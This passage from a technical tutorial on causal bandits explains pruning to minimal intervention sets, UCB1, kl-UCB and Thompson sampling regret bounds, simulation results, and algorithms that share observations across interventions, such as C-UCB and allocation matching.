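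The theorem then has the same form as with one reward. A set is worth trying if and only if the method returns that set when applied after cutting the arrows into it. In the counterexample, the sets worth trying are $\{X_3\}$ and $\{X_2, X_3\}$. In two larger graphs from the same paper, the 2025 rule keeps five sets where two are enough.

Pruning from the graph can still leave arms that are not Pareto-optimal. In the example with three arms, do() could be Pareto-optimal in another model because X and the first reward share a hidden cause, so the learner has to rule it out from data. The algorithm of Elahi and colleagues always plays the remaining arm it has played least. It keeps upper and lower confidence limits for each of an arm's rewards, and drops an arm once some random mixture of other arms has lower limits above that arm's upper limits on every reward.

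Elahi and colleagues tested this on the three arms in 50 runs of 25,000 rounds. Their algorithm dropped do() in every run, after about 12,900 rounds on average. A version that compared arms only in pairs never dropped do() and played it in a third of all rounds. By their measure, each play of do() adds 1/12 to the regret, because the mixture above yields 1/12 more on both rewards. Total regret was about 359 for the algorithm with mixtures and 694 for the pairwise version.

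## Exploring the remaining interventions with upper confidence bounds

Pruning shortens the list of arms, but the learner still has to play those that remain to find out which is best. In the running example, the remaining arms are do(Z=0), do(Z=1), do(X=0) and do(X=1). Lee and Bareinboim run a standard bandit algorithm on the shortened list. It uses only the record of arms played and rewards received, and makes no further use of the graph.

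One standard choice is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced UCB1, the version that later papers usually mean by "UCB", in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*.

### Deriving the index

Suppose the learner has played an arm N times and its average reward is $\hat\mu$. The true mean $\mu$ could be higher. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely it is to be higher by some margin m or more, provided all rewards lie between 0 and 1:

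$$P(\mu \ge \hat\mu + m) \le e^{-2Nm^2}.$$

This holds for every reward distribution on that range, so the learner does not need to know the model's equations. It only has to decide how small the probability of an error should be. UCB1 uses $t^{-4}$ after t rounds. Setting $e^{-2Nm^2} = t^{-4}$ and solving for m gives the margin, and adding the margin to the average gives the arm's index:

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}.$$

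UCB1 plays every arm once, then always plays the arm with the highest index. An arm's margin shrinks when the learner plays it and grows slowly when the learner plays another arm, so the learner eventually retries even an arm with a poor record.

The index depends on neither the gaps nor the total number of rounds T. If a randomized trial instead tests all arms equally for a fixed period and then commits to the apparent winner, the best length for the test period depends on both. Bareinboim and colleagues compared the two approaches on a pair of arms with a gap of 0.1. A trial of well-chosen length did slightly better than UCB, but UCB generally did better than trials whose length was chosen without knowing the gap and T.

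### A few rounds by hand

Suppose the learner plays the four arms once each and gets rewards of 1 from do(Z=0), 0 from do(Z=1), 1 from do(X=0) and 0 from do(X=1). Each arm then has a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln 4} \approx 1.67$. The table gives the four indices before each of the next five rounds. Ties go to the arm further left.

| Round | do(Z=0) | do(Z=1) | do(X=0) | do(X=1) | Arm played | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
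| 5 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 1.67 | do(Z=0) | 1 |
| 6 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 2.79 | 1.79 | do(X=0) | 0 |
| 7 | 2.34 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 1.89 | do(Z=0) | 1 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.97 | do(Z=0) | 1 |
| 9 | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.94 | 2.04 | do(Z=1) | 0 |

In round 6, do(X=0) has the highest index because its only reward so far was a lucky 1. The second play lowers its average to 0.5 and narrows its margin, so its index drops from 2.79 to 1.84. By round 9, do(Z=0) has given a reward of 1 on all four plays, but the learner tries do(Z=1) again because a single failure is weak evidence. It plays do(X=1) in round 10 for the same reason.

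All these indices are above 1, the highest possible reward, so the margins still matter more than the averages, and they will for hundreds of plays.

### How often UCB1 plays a poor arm

Take an arm $a$ with gap $\Delta$ and current margin $m$. UCB1 can prefer it to the best arm only if at least one of these is true:

- The best arm's average is too low by at least its own margin.
- Arm $a$'s average is too high by at least its own margin.
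- The gap is smaller than $2m$.

If none is true, then

$$\hat\mu_a + m \;<\; \mu_a + 2m \;\le\; \mu_a + \Delta \;=\; \mu^* \;<\; \text{index of the best arm},$$

so the learner plays the best arm or some third arm instead. The first two conditions are errors that the margins make rare. The third requires $2\sqrt{2\ln t/N_a} > \Delta$, which stops being possible once $N_a$ reaches $8\ln T/\Delta^2$. After that, the learner returns to arm $a$ only because of one of the rare errors.

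There is a complication, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls "the delicate point" of the proof. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed number of plays, but here the number of plays depends on the rewards so far. Auer and colleagues deal with this by adding up the error probabilities for every possible pair of play counts for the two arms. In round t there are at most $t^2$ pairs, each with an error probability of at most $2t^{-4}$. The total for the round is at most $2/t^2$, and these totals sum to $\pi^2/3$ however long the experiment runs. Hence

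$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

The gap is squared in the bound because the error of an average shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learner can reliably reject an arm once this error is much smaller than the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of plays needed. The logarithm arises because the learner occasionally goes back to check the arm. With T = 10,000, the bound is 465 plays for an arm with a gap of 0.4 and 119 for one with a gap of 0.8.

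The constant 8 depends on the choice of margin. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* uses an error probability of $t^{-3}$, which narrows the margin and lowers the 8 to 6. The result also holds when the rewards of different arms depend on each other, so it still applies when arms in a causal bandit share hidden causes.

### Regret bounds with and without the gaps

Each play of arm $a$ costs $\Delta_a$. Multiplying the bound on plays by the gap and adding up the inferior arms gives UCB1's gap-dependent regret bound:

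$$R_T \le 8\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a\Delta_a.$$

An arm with a small gap adds more to this bound than one with a large gap, because the learner takes much longer to reject it. For very small gaps, the bound is far too loose. With a gap of 0.001 and T = 10,000, one arm contributes about 73,700 to the bound, although playing it in every round would add only 10 to the regret.

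A second bound avoids this by leaving the gaps out. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) derives it from the same condition on the margin, with slightly different constants. Apart from the rare errors, the learner plays arm $a$ a total of $N_a$ times only if $\Delta_a$ is at most about $\sqrt{8\ln T/N_a}$. The arm's total cost $\Delta_aN_a$ is therefore at most about $\sqrt{8N_a\ln T}$. The counts of all K arms add up to T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the $\sqrt{N_a}$ is at most $\sqrt{KT}$. This gives

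$$R_T \lesssim \sqrt{8KT\ln T}.$$

No algorithm can do much better than UCB in the worst case. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that every algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem. It also notes that choosing the margin more carefully, as the MOSS algorithm does, removes UCB's extra logarithmic factor.

The apparent benefit of pruning depends on which bound we use. Pruning from nine arms to four divides the gap-free bound by only $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$. In the gap-dependent bound, discarding an inferior arm removes its entire term.

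### The running example over 10,000 rounds

The four retained arms include three inferior ones, with gaps of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The full list of nine has seven arms with a gap of 0.4 and one with a gap of 0.8. Since $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.21$, the gap-dependent bounds are

$$8(9.21)\left(\tfrac{2}{0.4}+\tfrac{1}{0.8}\right) + 4.29(1.6) \approx 467$$

for four arms and

$$8(9.21)\left(\tfrac{7}{0.4}+\tfrac{1}{0.8}\right) + 4.29(3.6) \approx 1{,}397$$

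for nine. The gap-free bounds are about 1,717 and 2,575, so knowing the gaps gives a much better guarantee here.

A learner that always sets both X and Z does far worse in the long run, because it loses 0.4 per round indefinitely relative to do(Z=0). UCB1's logarithmic guarantee doesn't cover this loss, since it only bounds regret relative to the best arm available to the learner.

| Rounds | UCB1 bound, four arms | UCB1 bound, nine arms | Regret from always setting both variables |
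|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 352 | 1,052 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 467 | 1,397 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 583 | 1,742 | 40,000 |

The first two columns give upper bounds on regret rather than predictions of it. The bound of 1,052 in the first row is uninformative, because the learner would lose less than that even by playing the worst arm 1,000 times. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) points out that a significant gap remains between such bounds and the actual regret of UCB algorithms, and derives more precise predictions for UCB1.

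### kl-UCB and Thompson sampling

UCB1's margin depends only on how often the learner has played an arm. But for rewards of 0 or 1, an average near either end is more informative than an average near one half. An arm with a mean of 0.5, for example, is very unlikely to pay 1 twenty times in a row. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, take this into account by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

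$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which measures how quickly rewards with mean p rule out a mean of q. In its simplest form, the kl-UCB index of an arm is the largest q for which $N_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a, q) \le \ln t$.

Before round 9 of the game above, the kl-UCB indices are 1 for do(Z=0), 0.97 for do(X=0), and 0.875 for both do(Z=1) and do(X=1). The learner therefore stays with do(Z=0), whereas UCB1 went back to do(Z=1).

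The divergence also appears in a limit that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. In the long run, any algorithm that performs well on every problem must play an inferior arm at least about $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)$ times. For 0-or-1 rewards, kl-UCB achieves this rate. In the running example, $\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.9) \approx 0.51$, so the learner needs about $2\ln T$ plays to reject do(X=0), while the UCB1 bound allows $50\ln T$. At T = 10,000, the leading term of kl-UCB's regret is about 19 with four arms and 55 with nine. Pruning still cuts it to about a third. (The limit assumes that the learner can find out about an arm only by playing it, which need not be so in a causal bandit.)

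Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses randomness instead of a margin. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean. In every round it draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. For 0-or-1 rewards, the learner usually starts by treating all values of the mean as equally likely, which gives a Beta(s+1, f+1) distribution after s ones and f zeros. Before round 9, do(Z=0) has a Beta(5, 1) distribution and do(Z=1) has Beta(1, 2). The draw for do(Z=1) exceeds the draw for do(Z=0) with probability 1/21, so an arm with a poor record can still be played occasionally. For 0-or-1 rewards, the regret of Thompson sampling has the same leading term as that of kl-UCB.

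A simpler rule, ε-greedy, plays a random arm with probability ε and the arm with the best average otherwise. With a fixed ε, it keeps exploring at the same rate, so its regret grows linearly. Auer and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound for a version in which ε falls as 1/t, but the learner must know a lower bound on the smallest nonzero gap. In their simulations of 100,000 rounds, this version nearly always performed best when well tuned, but its performance deteriorated quickly otherwise. It explores all the poor arms equally, so even when tuned it did worse if there were many of them and their quality varied, as is often the case with an unpruned list of interventions.

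### Three simulations of pruning

Lee and Bareinboim tested how much pruning helps by running kl-UCB and Thompson sampling on four lists of arms: those for the POMISs, those for all minimal intervention sets, every possible arm ("brute force"), and only the arms that set every variable ("all at once").

Task 1 uses the four-variable graph, without hidden confounders, from the discussion of redundant variables. Task 2 is the noisier version of the running example, and task 3 uses the graph with S, T, W, X and Z. Lee and Bareinboim repeated each simulation 300 times. The regret figures below are for kl-UCB in task 1 and Thompson sampling in tasks 2 and 3.

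| List of arms | Task 1, round 1,000 | Task 2, round 1,000 | Task 3, round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMISs | 3.0 (4 arms) | 16.1 (4 arms) | 91.4 (16 arms) |
| Minimal intervention sets | 48.0 (49 arms) | 21.4 (5 arms) | 472.4 (75 arms) |
| Brute force | 72.0 (81 arms) | 42.9 (9 arms) | 1,469.0 (243 arms) |
| All at once | 12.0 (16 arms) | 272.1 (4 arms) | 2,784.8 (32 arms) |

Intervening on every variable at once works in task 1, where fixing the reward's parents is best and the other two variables make no difference. Its regret is still four times that of using the POMISs, because the learner has to explore four copies of each useful arm separately. In tasks 2 and 3, this strategy never plays the best arm. In task 3, the best of its 32 arms has an expected reward about 0.26 below that of the best arm overall, which accounts for roughly 2,645 of its regret. The rest comes from playing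 even worse arms.

### How to read a regret curve

Papers usually plot cumulative regret against the number of rounds. The height of the curve is the total loss so far, and its slope is the current loss per round. If the curve flattens, the learner is now playing the best arm almost every time, but if it settles into a straight upward line, the learner has stopped improving.

In task 2, regret with the POMIS list rises only from 16.1 at round 1,000 to 18.1 at round 5,000, or 0.0005 per round. Brute force's regret rises from 42.9 to 54.2 over the same period, so it still loses a little reward to exploration. The all-at-once strategy's regret rises by about 0.27 per round throughout.

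Some papers use a logarithmic scale for the rounds. Logarithmic regret then appears as a straight line whose slope gives the constant in front of $\ln T$, while linear regret curves sharply upward. On an ordinary scale, a straight line means that regret is linear.

Curves also average over many runs, which can hide how often the learner still chooses badly. Lee and Bareinboim therefore plot the share of runs in which the learner picks a best arm. In task 3, this share first reached 95% at round 684 with the POMIS list and at round 3,544 with the minimal intervention sets. Brute force was at 85% after 10,000 rounds.

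We can plot the regret curve only in a simulation, because computing regret requires the best arm's true mean. In the running example, a learner's average reward would settle at 0.5 if it always set both variables, and it could not tell from its data that another arm has a mean reward of 0.9.

### When fewer arms mean proportionally less regret

Lee and Bareinboim observe that regret fell roughly in proportion to the number of inferior arms on the list. This follows from the decomposition of regret, in which each inferior arm adds its own term. If the terms are similar in size, the total depends on how many inferior arms there are.

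In task 1 the regret exactly equals the number of inferior arms in each list: 3, 48, 72 and 12. The best arm in this task gives a reward of 1 every time, so its kl-UCB index is always 1. Any other arm's index drops below 1 after its first reward of 0 and stays there, so the learner never plays that arm again. An arm with gap $\Delta$ gives a 0 with probability $\Delta$, so its first 0 takes $1/\Delta$ plays on average. Each play adds $\Delta$ to the expected regret, so every inferior arm adds exactly 1 in expectation, whatever its gap.

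In the other tasks, the ratio of regrets matches the ratio of inferior arms less closely. In task 2, brute force has 8 inferior arms and the POMIS list has 3, a ratio of 2.67, but the ratio of their regrets at round 5,000 was 2.99. Most of the discarded arms are copies of do(X=0) and do(X=1), whose gaps are about 0.27. Rejecting one of these adds more regret than rejecting do(Z=1), which stays on the list and has a gap of 0.55. Weighting each arm by its regret in the Lai–Robbins limit gives a predicted ratio of 2.92.

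For task 3, Lee and Bareinboim compare a measured ratio of 16.07 with 242/15, or 16.13, which is the ratio of inferior arms if each set has a single best arm. But T cancels out of the reward in their model, so two of the 16 arms and three of the 243 tie for best, and the ratio is 240/14, or 17.1. The measured ratio should move toward 17.1, since brute force had not yet converged.

If the gaps differed more, the reduction in regret would no longer be proportional to the number of discarded arms. In the UCB1 bound, discarding one arm with a gap of 0.1 reduces regret by about as much as discarding eight arms with gaps of 0.8 each. The graph does not show the gaps, so the number of discarded arms is only a rough guide to the reduction.

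Short experiments are another exception. In the running example, the average gap is 0.4 for the nine arms, for the four retained arms and for the four arms that set both variables. The learner therefore loses 0.4 per round on average with any of these lists while it tries each arm for the first time. The shorter POMIS list helps only after this first pass, because it lets the learner start to favor do(Z=0) sooner.

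Removing duplicates can even hurt at first. In task 1, 9 of the 81 brute-force arms tie for best because the list includes redundant copies of the same intervention, but only 1 of the 49 arms for minimal intervention sets is best. A learner choosing at random would therefore find a best arm 11% of the time with the brute-force arms and 2% of the time with the minimal intervention sets.

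## Sharing observations between interventions

With UCB or Thompson sampling on a pruned list, the learner gets information about an arm only by playing it. If it also observes the other variables after each round, a single play can improve its estimates for many arms, and its regret can fall below the Lai–Robbins lower bound.

### Averaging over the reward's parents

Suppose the reward shares no hidden cause with any of its ancestors. An arm can then affect the reward only by changing the values of the reward parents. Call each combination of their values a parent setting. Write $\mu_z$ for the mean reward at setting z, and $P(z \mid a)$ for the probability that arm $a$ produces that setting. The mean reward of the arm is

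$$\mu_a = \sum_z \mu_z\,P(z \mid a).$$

Arms differ in the probabilities of each parent setting but share the same means $\mu_z$, so a reward observed under one arm is evidence about every arm that can produce the same parent setting.

Lu, Meisami and colleagues (2019) built two algorithms on this identity in *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge*. Like Lattimore and colleagues, they assume the learner already knows $P(z \mid a)$ for every arm. With n parents that each take k values, the learner then has to learn only the $k^n$ means $\mu_z$, regardless of the number of arms.

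Their first algorithm, causal UCB or C-UCB, puts the confidence margins on the parent settings instead of the arms. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. For each parent setting, take the average reward $\hat\mu_z$ over the $N_z$ rounds in which that setting has occurred.
2. Add a margin to get the setting's index, $U_z = \hat\mu_z + 2\sqrt{\ln T/N_z}$.
3. Compute each arm's index as the weighted average $\sum_z U_z\,P(z \mid a)$.
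4. Play the arm with the highest index, observe the reward and its parents, and update the record of the setting that occurred.

The margin allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, a margin half as wide gives the same confidence.

In an example with six binary variables, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the reward parents, and $V_1$ to $V_4$ lie upstream. After 1,000 rounds of a 10,000-round experiment with 0-or-1 rewards, the learner might have the following record. The indices use the narrower margin.

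| $(W_1, W_2)$ | Rounds seen | Average reward | Index | Probability under do($V_1$=1) | Probability under do($V_1$=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 400 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 300 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 200 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 100 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The index of do($V_1$=1) is $0.1(0.35) + 0.2(0.58) + 0.3(0.71) + 0.4(1.10) \approx 0.81$, and the index of do($V_1$=0) is about 0.57. The learner can compute both even if it has never played either arm.

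The second algorithm, causal Thompson sampling (C-TS), keeps a distribution for each parent setting instead of each arm. It draws once from each distribution, averages the draws for each arm $a$ using the same weights $P(z \mid a)$, and plays the arm with the highest average.

### Why the number of arms drops out of the bound

Suppose every average is within its margin of the true mean. The index of the best arm is then at least $\mu^*$, and the arm that C-UCB plays has an index at least as high. The loss in a round is therefore at most the amount by which the played arm's index exceeds its own mean, which is at most

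$$\sum_z 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{N_z}}\;P(z \mid a_t).$$

This is an average over the parent settings that the arm might produce. Over many rounds, the total stays close to what we get by counting only the settings that actually occurred. A setting that occurs $N_z$ times then contributes at most

$$\sum_{s=1}^{N_z} 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{s}} \le 8\sqrt{N_z\ln T}.$$

Summing over the settings, as over the arms in the gap-free UCB bound, gives a total of at most $8\sqrt{k^nT\ln T}$, so the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{k^nT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Lu and colleagues prove a Bayesian regret bound of the same order for C-TS.

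The reward parents can be replaced by any set of observed variables that separates the settable variables from the reward, provided the learner knows how those variables are distributed under each arm. This helps when the reward parents are unobserved.

### When sharing adds something to pruning

If the learner can set all six variables in the example, it has $3^6 = 729$ arms but only four parent settings. At T = 10,000, the leading terms of the two bounds are

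$$\sqrt{729 \times 10{,}000} = 2{,}700 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{4 \times 10{,}000} = 200.$$

These figures show how the bounds scale, not how much reward the learner will lose. With its constant and logarithm restored, the gap-free UCB bound for 729 arms is about 23,000, which is more than the learner can lose in 10,000 rounds.

However, pruning alone does just as well here. With no hidden confounders, the only arms worth keeping are the four that set both $W_1$ and $W_2$. Each produces a single parent setting with certainty, so C-UCB becomes an ordinary UCB rule with four arms. The leading term is again 200, and the learner doesn't need to know the parent distributions.

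The same is true of the problem that Lu and colleagues use to prove that standard UCB can do badly. It has N independent binary variables, and only the first affects the reward. Pruning would leave two arms. Without it, UCB has to reject two-thirds of the $3^N$ arms separately, and its regret comes arbitrarily close to the order of $\sqrt{3^NT}$.

Sharing observations helps mainly when the learner cannot set the reward parents. If the learner cannot set $W_1$ and $W_2$, and each of $V_1$ to $V_4$ directly affects at least one of them, pruning leaves the 16 arms that set all four upstream variables. The leading terms are then 400 for UCB and 200 for C-UCB. With ten upstream variables, pruning would leave 1,024 arms, and the leading terms would be 3,200 for UCB and 200 for C-UCB.

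### What the experiments compared

Lu and colleagues simulated this kind of problem. The reward has four binary parents that the learner cannot set directly, and each parent depends on its own settable variable with three values. That gives 256 arms and 16 parent settings. Within a few hundred rounds, the causal algorithms had about a third of the regret of standard UCB and Thompson sampling.

Sharing may not account for all of this gain, since the standard algorithms used the unpruned list. UCB needs 256 rounds to try every arm once, and pruning would have cut the list to 81 arms.

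A second simulation gives better evidence for sharing. It varied the number of values each settable variable could take from two to six, which raises the number of arms from 81 to 2,401 but leaves the 16 parent settings unchanged. The causal algorithms' regret after 5,000 rounds did not depend on the number of values, while the standard algorithms' regret kept increasing with it. Pruning could not have prevented that increase, because the pruned list also grows, from 16 arms to 1,296.

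The last simulation was modeled on email campaigns at Adobe. The learner chooses the product, the purpose of the email and the time of day. Clicks depend on the subject length, the template and the time of day. There are 80 arms, or 36 after pruning, and 12 parent settings. Under the paper's probabilities, the click rate is 0.49 without intervening and 0.62 with the best choice, a promotional email for Photoshop or Acrobat sent in the morning. Both causal algorithms had much lower regret than their standard versions, again without pruning.

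### The price of knowing the parent distributions

In the example with 729 arms, the learner has four means to estimate. But it must be given three independent probabilities for each arm, or 2,187 in total, which is a lot to know about a system before learning which intervention is best.

Sometimes the knowledge is realistic. In the email problem, the company draws each message from a pool for the chosen product and purpose, so it can count how many messages in each pool have short subject lines. And if there are no hidden confounders at all, the 2,187 probabilities follow from a much smaller set. The distribution under any arm is a product of the conditional probabilities of the variables that the arm does not set:

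$$P(\mathbf{v} \mid do(\mathbf{x})) = \prod_{V_i \notin \mathbf{X}} P(v_i \mid pa_i).$$

If $V_1$ to $V_4$ are independent and each reward parent depends on two of them, 12 numbers are enough. Records of the undisturbed system could supply them.

These numbers are often unknown. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (Abouei, Shahverdikondori and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing among doctors. Each doctor prescribes some treatments more often than others, at rates the learner doesn't know, and the patient's outcome depends only on the treatment. The learner can pool outcomes for the same treatment across doctors, but it must also learn each doctor's prescribing rates.

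Pooling can still save many trials. The variance of a reward under arm $a$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid a) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid z) \mid a] + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_z \mid a).$$

The first part of the variance comes from randomness in the reward at a given parent setting, and the second from randomness in which setting the arm produces. If the learner knew every $\mu_z$, only the second part would affect its estimate of an arm's mean. Taking the averages in the table as the true means, do($V_1$=1) has a total variance of 0.245, of which the second part is 0.042. A learner that knew every $\mu_z$ would therefore need about a sixth as many plays of that arm to estimate its mean equally well.

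Abouei and colleagues study how many rounds a learner needs to identify the best arm with a chosen probability of error. They derive a lower bound on this number when both the reward means and the distributions are unknown, and give an algorithm that approaches it as the allowed error shrinks. The algorithm must exactly solve an optimization problem that is generally hard, so they also give an easier approximation. In their experiments, using the observed treatments or their equivalent reduced the number of rounds compared with ignoring them. These results do not bound cumulative regret.

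### Regret that stops growing

When the parent distributions are known, regret need not grow with T. Nair, Patil and Sinha (2020) prove this for an algorithm called C-UCB-2 in *Budgeted and Non-budgeted Causal Bandits*. Their proof also requires that any parent setting possible under one arm be possible under every arm.

Under this positivity condition, the learner can learn about all the arms while playing only the best one, so it doesn't have to keep checking inferior arms. In ordinary bandits, those checks make regret grow logarithmically. If some parent setting occurred only under inferior arms, the learner might have to keep playing them.

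Let $c_z$ be the lowest probability of setting z under any arm. C-UCB-2 estimates each arm's mean from the identity and adds a margin:

$$\sum_z \hat\mu_z\,P(z \mid a) + \zeta_a\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k^nt^2/2)}{t}}, \qquad \zeta_a = \sum_z\frac{P(z \mid a)}{c_z}.$$

The margin shrinks with the number of rounds t rather than the number of plays of arm $a$. Once the margin is less than half an inferior arm's gap, the learner almost never plays that arm again. Unlike C-UCB, the algorithm does not require T in advance.

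The regret bound does not depend on T, but it can be very large. Suppose do($V_1$=0) and do($V_1$=1) in the table are the only two arms, with true means of 0.38 and 0.57. Both have $\zeta_a = 7.5$. By the theorem's formula, the learner is guaranteed to have rejected do($V_1$=0) only after about 153,000 rounds, and the regret bound is about 29,000. Playing the worse arm in all of the first 10,000 rounds would give a regret of only 1,900. Rarer parent settings make the bound larger still, because the number of rounds grows with the square of $\zeta_a$.

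Since the two arms have the same $\zeta_a$, their margins are always equal, and C-UCB-2 plays the arm with the higher estimate. Every round improves the estimates for both arms, so C-UCB-2 cannot get stuck on the inferior arm, as a learner using this rule in an ordinary bandit could.

Nair and colleagues tested C-UCB-2 on four arms with mean rewards between 0.2405 and 0.2595. Averaged over 500 runs, its regret soon leveled off, while C-UCB's kept rising. They present this as confirmation of the theorem, but the runs lasted only 100 rounds. With the probabilities they give, the theorem doesn't limit plays of even the worst arm until about 6.7 million rounds. A more likely explanation is that the four arms have nearly the same $\zeta_a$, so the algorithm always played the arm with the highest estimate, and the reward noise was small enough for that to work right away.

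Positivity fails whenever an arm sets a reward parent. Under do($W_1$=0), for example, $W_1$ is never 1. The result is therefore useful in the same situation as C-UCB, where the arms affect the reward parents but cannot set them directly. Nair and colleagues conjecture that C-UCB-2 also matches the worst-case bound of C-UCB, but do not prove it.

### Sharing when there are hidden confounders

The identity behind these algorithms does not hold in the running example, Z → X → Y, because of its hidden confounder. C-UCB would rate do(), do(Z=0) and do(Z=1) as equal, since X has the same distribution under each, and its regret can grow linearly.

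Identification formulas still allow some sharing, because they express an arm's reward distribution in terms of data from other arms. The do-calculus shows which formulas the graph allows. One of them, $P(y \mid do(Z=z)) = P(y \mid Z=z)$, lets rounds of do() with Z = 0 count as plays of do(Z=0).

Lee and Bareinboim used such formulas in their 2019 work on non-manipulable variables. According to *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, their method derives several estimates of an arm's reward distribution and combines them, giving more weight to those with less variance. It then feeds the combined estimate to kl-UCB or Thompson sampling, which choose only among the POMISs. This reduced regret in simulations, but they did not prove a regret bound.

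Formulas alone are not enough for the running example. No formula gives the mean of any of the four retained arms from the other three. But data from some arms can still put limits on the others. If X turns out to be 1 in a round of do(Z=z), the reward is the same as it would have been under do(X=1), because Z affects the reward only through X. Hence

$$P(X{=}1, Y{=}1 \mid do(Z{=}z)) \;\le\; \mu_{do(X=1)} \;\le\; 1 - P(X{=}1, Y{=}0 \mid do(Z{=}z)).$$

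Under do(Z=0), the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, so the mean of do(X=1) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. Under do(Z=1), they are 0.05 and 0.45, so the mean lies between 0.05 and 0.55. Combining the two ranges puts the mean between 0.45 and 0.55, and the same limits hold for do(X=0). After playing the two arms that set Z enough times, the learner could reject both arms that set X without playing them.

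Playing only do(Z=0), the best arm, would not rule out a mean of 0.95 for do(X=1), so the learner also has to explore other arms. Each play of do(Z=1) adds 0.8 to the expected regret, twice as much as a play of do(X=1), but it provides evidence against all three inferior arms.

Wei, Elahi and colleagues (2023) develop a general method for handling this trade-off in *Approximate Allocation Matching for Structural Causal Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. It uses the fact that a hidden cause, however complicated, can affect a variable with finitely many values only by changing how that variable responds to its parents. A binary Y with one binary parent X can respond in just four ways: always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. In the running example, X also has four possible responses to Z, so the probabilities of the 16 response pairs describe everything about the hidden confounder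 that matters for the arms.

Their algorithm first prunes the list to the POMIS arms and plays each one once. In every later round, it does the following:

1. Find all the models that fit the graph and are close enough to the data from every arm.
2. Compute an upper limit on each arm's mean reward over these models.
3. If one arm's average reward is above the upper limits of all the others, play it.
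4. Otherwise explore, usually by playing the arm with the highest upper limit. If some arm has had too small a share of the exploration so far, play the least-played arm instead.

"Allocation matching" is named for an ideal division of exploration between arms. Wei and colleagues prove that any algorithm that performs well on every model must eventually have regret of at least $C\ln T$. C measures the least regret an algorithm can incur while collecting enough evidence to rule out every model that matches the true one on what playing the best arm would show, but in which another arm is better. If no such model exists, C is zero, and regret need not grow with T. Finding the ideal division exactly may be infeasible, so the algorithm approximates it by playing the arm with the highest upper limit.

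Wei and colleagues prove a logarithmic upper bound on the regret of this approximation. For 0-or-1 rewards, this bound is no worse than the kl-UCB bound on the same arms, apart from small tuning constants, because extra data from other arms can only shrink the set of plausible models.

The simulations compared allocation matching with UCB, kl-UCB and Thompson sampling. These baselines were limited to the POMIS arms, so pruning could not explain any difference. The three graphs had 4, 8 and 12 POMIS arms. Over 800 rounds and 100 repetitions, allocation matching had the lowest average regret on every graph, and its advantage was greater on the two larger graphs.

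The drawback is the amount of computation required. A run of 800 rounds took about 2 minutes on the smallest graph and 20 minutes, or 1.5 seconds per decision, on the others. The number of possible responses also grows rapidly with the number of parents: a binary variable has 16 possible responses to two binary parents, 256 to three and 65,536 to four.

### Learning the whole model

If there are no hidden confounders, the learner can estimate each variable's conditional probabilities as it plays, instead of being given the parent distributions. In *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, the learner starts with a prior distribution for each variable's probabilities given its parents, and after each round it updates the distribution of every variable that the arm did not set. A single play can therefore improve the estimates of both how the arms affect the reward's parents and how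 those parents affect the reward.

The paper's version of causal Thompson sampling draws one complete model from the current distribution and plays the arm that is best in that model. Information-directed sampling instead weighs the cost of a play against what the learner expects to find out from it. For each arm, it estimates the expected loss $\Delta_t(a)$ and the information gain $g_t(a)$, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which arm is best. It then chooses the random mixture of arms, with probabilities $\pi(a)$, that minimizes

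$$\frac{\left(\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta_t(a)\right)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,g_t(a)}.$$

A mixture of at most two arms is always enough.

The arm that is most informative about the whole model may not be the most informative about which arm is best. On the graph X → Y, do() provides data on how X behaves naturally. But if X is rarely 0, the learner will find out more about which arm is best by playing do(X=0).

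With K arms, both algorithms have a Bayesian regret bound of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2}\,H\,T}, \qquad H = -\sum_a p_a\ln p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the prior probability that arm $a$ is best. H is the entropy of these probabilities and measures the initial uncertainty about which arm is best. For information-directed sampling, the bound in this form assumes exact calculation of the expected losses and information gains.

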